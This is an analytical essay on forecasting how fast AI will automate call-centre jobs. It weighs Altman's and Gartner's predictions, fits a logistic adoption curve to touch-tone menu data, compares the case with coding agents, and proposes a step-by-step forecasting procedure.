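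In May 2026 Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about AI's effect on jobs, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) shows that he was talking about entry-level jobs in general. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely*, he still expected customer support largely to disappear, with AI replacing support by phone and computer within the next few years. These reports contradict Sellers, who presents the remark, alongside the growth of Philippine outsourcing, as a reversal of the prediction about support.

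Altman's July forecast can't be checked because it had no date. "The next few years" is slightly more specific, and if it means three, he has until 2029. In the July speech he also claimed that AI support already made no mistakes, which was wrong. Altman sells the models that would replace workers, but he has also conceded a point that hurts the industry. In February 2026 he accused some companies of "AI washing", meaning that they blamed AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

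### Forecasts still open

Current forecasts disagree more than earlier ones did. Gartner (2025) predicted in March 2025 that by 2029 AI would resolve 80% of common customer service problems without a person and cut operating costs by 30%. Six months later, Gartner (2025) predicted that no Fortune 500 company (the 500 largest US companies by revenue) would have eliminated human customer service by 2028. Gartner (2026), which covers all occupations, expects companies to rehire 30% of the employees they replace with AI by 2029 unless they plan their workforces better. The Forrester figure comes from a Bloomberg article that Lenta.ru's *Половине сотрудников кол-центров предрекли потерю работы из-за ИИ* (2026) summarises in Russian.

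| Due | Forecast | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Half of the companies that cut service staff because of AI rehire (Gartner) | Even a few rehired people at each company would count. |
| 2028 | No Fortune 500 company has eliminated human service (Gartner) | A single company could prove it wrong. |
| 2029 | AI resolves 80% of common problems and cuts operating costs by 30% (Gartner) | If labour is 70% of costs and nothing else gets cheaper, labour costs must fall by 43%. |
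| 2029 | 16.8 million human agents (Cavell) | Headcount must grow by about 2.4% a year from 2025. |
| 2030 | Half of call centre workers may have lost their jobs (Forrester) | Headcount must fall by about 14% a year from mid-2026. |
| 2030 | A resolution by generative AI costs over $3 (Gartner) | Intercom's current price must triple. |

Headcount has been falling by about 2.2% a year in Revelio's data. For Cavell's forecast to be right, that trend would have to reverse, and for Forrester's, headcount would have to fall six times as fast. Centres could cut headcount at Forrester's pace without mass layoffs, because a fifth of agents leave every year and centres could replace fewer than a third of those who leave.

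Bloomberg's examples partly support Forrester's view. Microsoft had cut its customer service staff from about 50,000 to 40,000, and Uber announced in July 2026 that it would cut 10% of its customer service division. Both are large technology companies, though, and Microsoft's 20% cut took several years.

### Four dates that forecasts confuse

A forecast that "AI will automate call centres by 2030" could refer to any of four events, and they need not happen close together.

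| Event | What to measure | Routine text support so far |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do the task | Repeated success in independent tests, and customers who don't need to come back | The best models of 2026 solve more than 80% of simulated airline and retail requests. |
| The first firms use it | Launches, and surveys of adoption | Klarna launched its assistant in February 2024. |
| Most contacts go through it | The share of all contacts that it resolves | Klarna reported two-thirds of chats, and Salesforce about half of conversations. Few others report as much. |
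| Jobs fall | Human agents' paid hours, including those at suppliers | Headcount peaked in December 2023, with AI's part in the fall uncertain. |

Many failed forecasts use the date of one event as the date of another. Altman inferred directly from what an AI can do that the jobs would disappear. Gartner's forecast of chatbot adoption was accurate, but a quarter or a third of centres had a bot while bots completed about 1% of contacts. Anyone who had read it as a forecast of the share of contacts that bots would complete would have been wrong by a factor of 25 or more.

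Capability, deployment and falling headcount don't have to come in that order. Klarna launched its assistant four months before τ-bench was released, and at that release the best models still failed more than half of the test's requests. A company can deploy a system early if it gives it only easy questions. Headcount can also fall before the technology works, because managers may stop hiring in anticipation.

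The number of jobs can also stay level long after most contacts go through a machine. Gibson reports that in Gartner's summer 2026 survey, 71% of leaders were moving agents into different roles within customer service and 39% were moving them to other parts of the business, while only 20% used forced reductions. In Gartner's autumn 2025 survey, 55% said that staffing was stable while they served more customers. A forecaster who watches only job counts would miss the automation at such companies.

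Automation can take decades to replace the old system when the work around the task also has to change. This happened at AT&T, which retired its last manual exchange 59 years after introducing its first dial exchange.

### Fitting an adoption curve

The usual tool for estimating such gaps is the logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S. A few firms adopt first, others copy them at an increasing rate, and growth slows as the number of firms left to convert runs down. If s is the share that has adopted by year t:

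s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here m is the year in which half have adopted, and k sets the speed. The formula becomes easier to use when rearranged:

ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = k(t − m)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of adoption. It rises by k every year, in a straight line, so two observations are enough to find k. ContactBabel's figures for touch-tone menus in British call centres were 46% in 2004 and 68% in 2012:

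- in 2004, ln(0.46 ÷ 0.54) = −0.160
- in 2012, ln(0.68 ÷ 0.32) = 0.754
- k = (0.754 + 0.160) ÷ 8 = 0.114 a year

In log-odds, 10% is −2.197 and 90% is 2.197, a difference of 4.394. At 0.114 a year, the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 38 years. The curve passes 10% in 1986, 50% in 2005 and 90% at the end of 2024.

The 38-year estimate is close to worthless as a measure of the natural speed of call centre automation. A curve with two unknowns can pass exactly through any two points, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the curve is right. The 2009 figure of 56% allows a partial check. The 2004 and 2009 figures alone imply 55 years, while those for 2009 and 2012 imply 26. The 1986 date is also suspicious, since Peterson and Suhm put the arrival of touch-tone menus nearer to 1990.

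Chance explains some of this. If ContactBabel surveyed about 210 managers each time, as it did in 2009, sampling error alone could put the estimate anywhere from about 27 to 68 years. The date of the last data point is also uncertain. Call Centre Helper took the 68% from the latest guide available in early 2012, so managers may have answered in 2011, which would cut the estimate to 34 years.

The mix of small and large centres in the samples may also have changed. In the last survey, 56% of small centres had touch-tone menus, compared with 74% of medium ones and 81% of large ones. If half of the centres surveyed are small and a fifth are large, the average is 66%. If 30% are small and 35% are large, the average is 71%, even if no centre has installed a new menu. Counting centres equally also gives a 30-seat office the same weight as a 1,000-seat site that takes far more calls, so the share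 of callers who meet a menu is higher than the share of centres that have one.

The most damaging assumption is that every centre will adopt eventually. A ten-person office that answers the phone itself may never need a menu. ContactBabel's figures for workforce management software, which plans agents' shifts, show how far apart large and small centres can stay. It is a mature product that customers never see, and at the end of 2023 it was in use at 90% of large centres and 39% of small ones. If adoption levels off at some ceiling, the same two observations imply a much faster spread towards it:

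| Highest share that will ever adopt | Time from 10% to 90% of that share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 38 years |
| 90% | 32 years |
| 80% | 25 years |
| 70% | 12 years |

Nothing in the two observations helps a forecaster choose between these rows.

Logistic curves fitted to other measures give different speeds. The Dimension Data figures in Finextra's post, in which self-service grew from 10% to 31% of transactions in ten years, imply that growth from 10% to 90% would take 31 years. Scripted bots completed 2% of British web chats in 2015 and 19% in 2022, which implies 13 years for the same growth and a share of about 49% in 2026. The bots' curve was getting steeper, since most of the growth came after 2019, and the pandemic may explain part of that. A logistic curve also assumes that the product stays the same, but LLM support agents began replacing scripted bots in 2023.

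### Does delay in call centres mean delay elsewhere?

The case for generalising from call centres is that they should be among the easiest workplaces to automate. They handle huge numbers of similar requests, time and record every call, already work from scripts, and lose so many staff each year that they can shrink without layoffs. If automation took decades there, it should take longer in hospitals, law firms or construction, where the work varies more and nobody measures it as closely.

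This is a good argument against forecasting fast automation merely because a job looks routine. It is weaker as a forecast for capable AI, partly because call centres are hard to automate in some ways. A bot that answers customers has no colleague checking what it says, and it needs access to old account systems. The savings from replacing a person are also small, because wages are often low and the company can cut them further by moving the job abroad. An American firm that automates a typical short call at Intercom's price saves about $1.50. Automating an hour of a lawyer's or programmer's work could save far more, which would justify much more effort to make the system fit.

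Much of the delay also occurred when the machines couldn't do the work. As Patel would point out, the adoption of systems that understand only listed phrases is a poor guide to how fast systems that understand ordinary speech will spread. The evidence since 2024 is more relevant but covers less than three years.

#### Systems that connect themselves

Integration was a large part of the cost of the older systems. In 2022, Gartner forecast that adoption would be slow at first because companies needed expensive specialists to build each conversation path and then had to maintain it. Large projects could take several years. Integration cost $1,000 to $1,500 for each automated agent, so Gartner expected early use mainly at organisations with 2,500 or more human agents.

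LLM support agents don't need someone to script every path through a conversation, and models that write code can build some of the connections to account systems. How much time this saves depends on how much of the delay was engineering. Suppose, hypothetically, that an eight-month project, like American Airlines' speech system in 1998, consists of five months of engineering and three months of security checks, approvals and arguments between departments. If AI cuts the engineering time by 90%, the project takes three and a half months, and even with instant engineering it would take three. A company could shorten those three months only by trusting the system more or consulting fewer people, and it could adopt a more capable model without doing either.

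The disagreement between Patel and Narayanan and Kapoor therefore depends on how much of the delay is technical work and how much is reorganisation. Patel's view requires most of it to be technical work. The quick moves at Klarna and Salesforce don't settle the question, because both companies had little to reorganise. A regional insurer that moved as fast in 2027 would be much stronger evidence for Patel's view.

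#### Coding agents

Software development is the best counterexample to slow diffusion, because programmers took up AI assistants quickly. The Next Web describes engineers as already writing less code and spending more time designing systems and reviewing what AI has written. Programmers can adopt these tools without waiting for much of the reorganisation that slowed call centres. Their work is already text on a computer, automated tests catch many mistakes, and an individual programmer can often start using a new tool the same day.

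But people often compare call centre and coding tools that get different amounts of human review. A programmer with a coding agent still reviews the work, so the closest equivalent in a call centre is a human agent whose software drafts replies. Those tools have spread fairly easily too, and about two-thirds of Philippine digital services exporters already use AI of some kind. A bot that answers customers alone is more like a coding agent that changes a bank's live software without human review, which companies have good reason to adopt more slowly.

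Customer support and software development fit Rabanser and colleagues' point that AI spreads more easily where a person checks its work. This matters for forecasting jobs, because a tool that needs a reviewer can be in use everywhere while the reviewers keep their jobs. How fast coding agents spread is therefore a poor guide to how fast LLM support agents will replace people. The comparison will become more informative as coding agents become reliable enough for companies to stop reviewing each change.

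### A procedure for a forecaster

1. Choose one of the four events and state it so that a stranger could check it, with a date, a place and a definition. "Half of all contacts to British call centres end in a resolution without a person by the end of 2030, not counting customers who return within a week" would do.
2. Find the share today, and check that it measures the same thing. The share of firms that own a system is not the share of contacts it resolves.
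3. Cut stated plans roughly in half and allow twice as long, as the speech recognition record suggests, unless newer surveys show that companies now do what they say.
4. Multiply the stages instead of guessing the total. Estimate separately how many contacts go to firms that use the system, how many of those the firm has connected, and how many of those it resolves.
5. Convert contacts into human time, because machines take the short ones first, and then allow for growth in contacts.
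6. Repeat the sum with a much better model. If the result barely moves, the forecast depends on organisations, and a model release should not change it much.

The table applies steps 4 and 5 to two invented cases for 2030.

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts that go to firms using the system | 70% | 90% |
| Share of those contacts that the firm has connected | 60% | 85% |
| Share of connected contacts resolved | 90% | 97% |
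| All contacts resolved without a person | 38% | 74% |
| Their length, compared with the average contact | 60% | 80% |
| Human time saved | 23% | 59% |
| Growth in contacts | 15% | 15% |
| Fall in human agents' hours | 11% | 53% |

Even in the slow case, most companies use a very good model, yet human hours fall only 11% over four years. The fast case roughly matches what Forrester describes. A perfect model would increase the slow case's fall to 14%, while connecting 85% of contacts instead of 60% would increase it to 22%. A forecaster therefore learns more from finding out what companies let their systems do than from the next test score.

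Some published figures would move such a forecast:

- **Organisations cutting agents because of AI.** Gartner's figure was 21% in summer 2026. A reading above 30% in 2027 would mean that managers had started carrying out their plans on time.
- **Problems solved entirely in self-service.** Gartner's customer surveys found 13% in 2020 and 14% in December 2023. Almost no LLM support agents were at work by then, so a new reading in the twenties would be some of the best evidence that they help customers as well as companies.
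- **Spending on AI compared with the whole budget.** Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 service leaders in April and May and found AI spending up 38% and total budgets up 2%. If AI was 5% of the budget, growth in the total paid for nearly all of the increase. If it was 20%, spending on everything else, mostly people, fell by about 7%.
- **Adoption by size of centre.** ContactBabel tracks AI and eleven other technologies in British centres of different sizes. If small centres catch up with large ones, the fixed cost of installing a system has fallen, as it should if AI can do the integration work.
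- **Time from contract to first resolved contact.** Vendors know this figure and rarely publish it. A fall from months to days at old banks and insurers would be strong evidence that capable systems can connect themselves.
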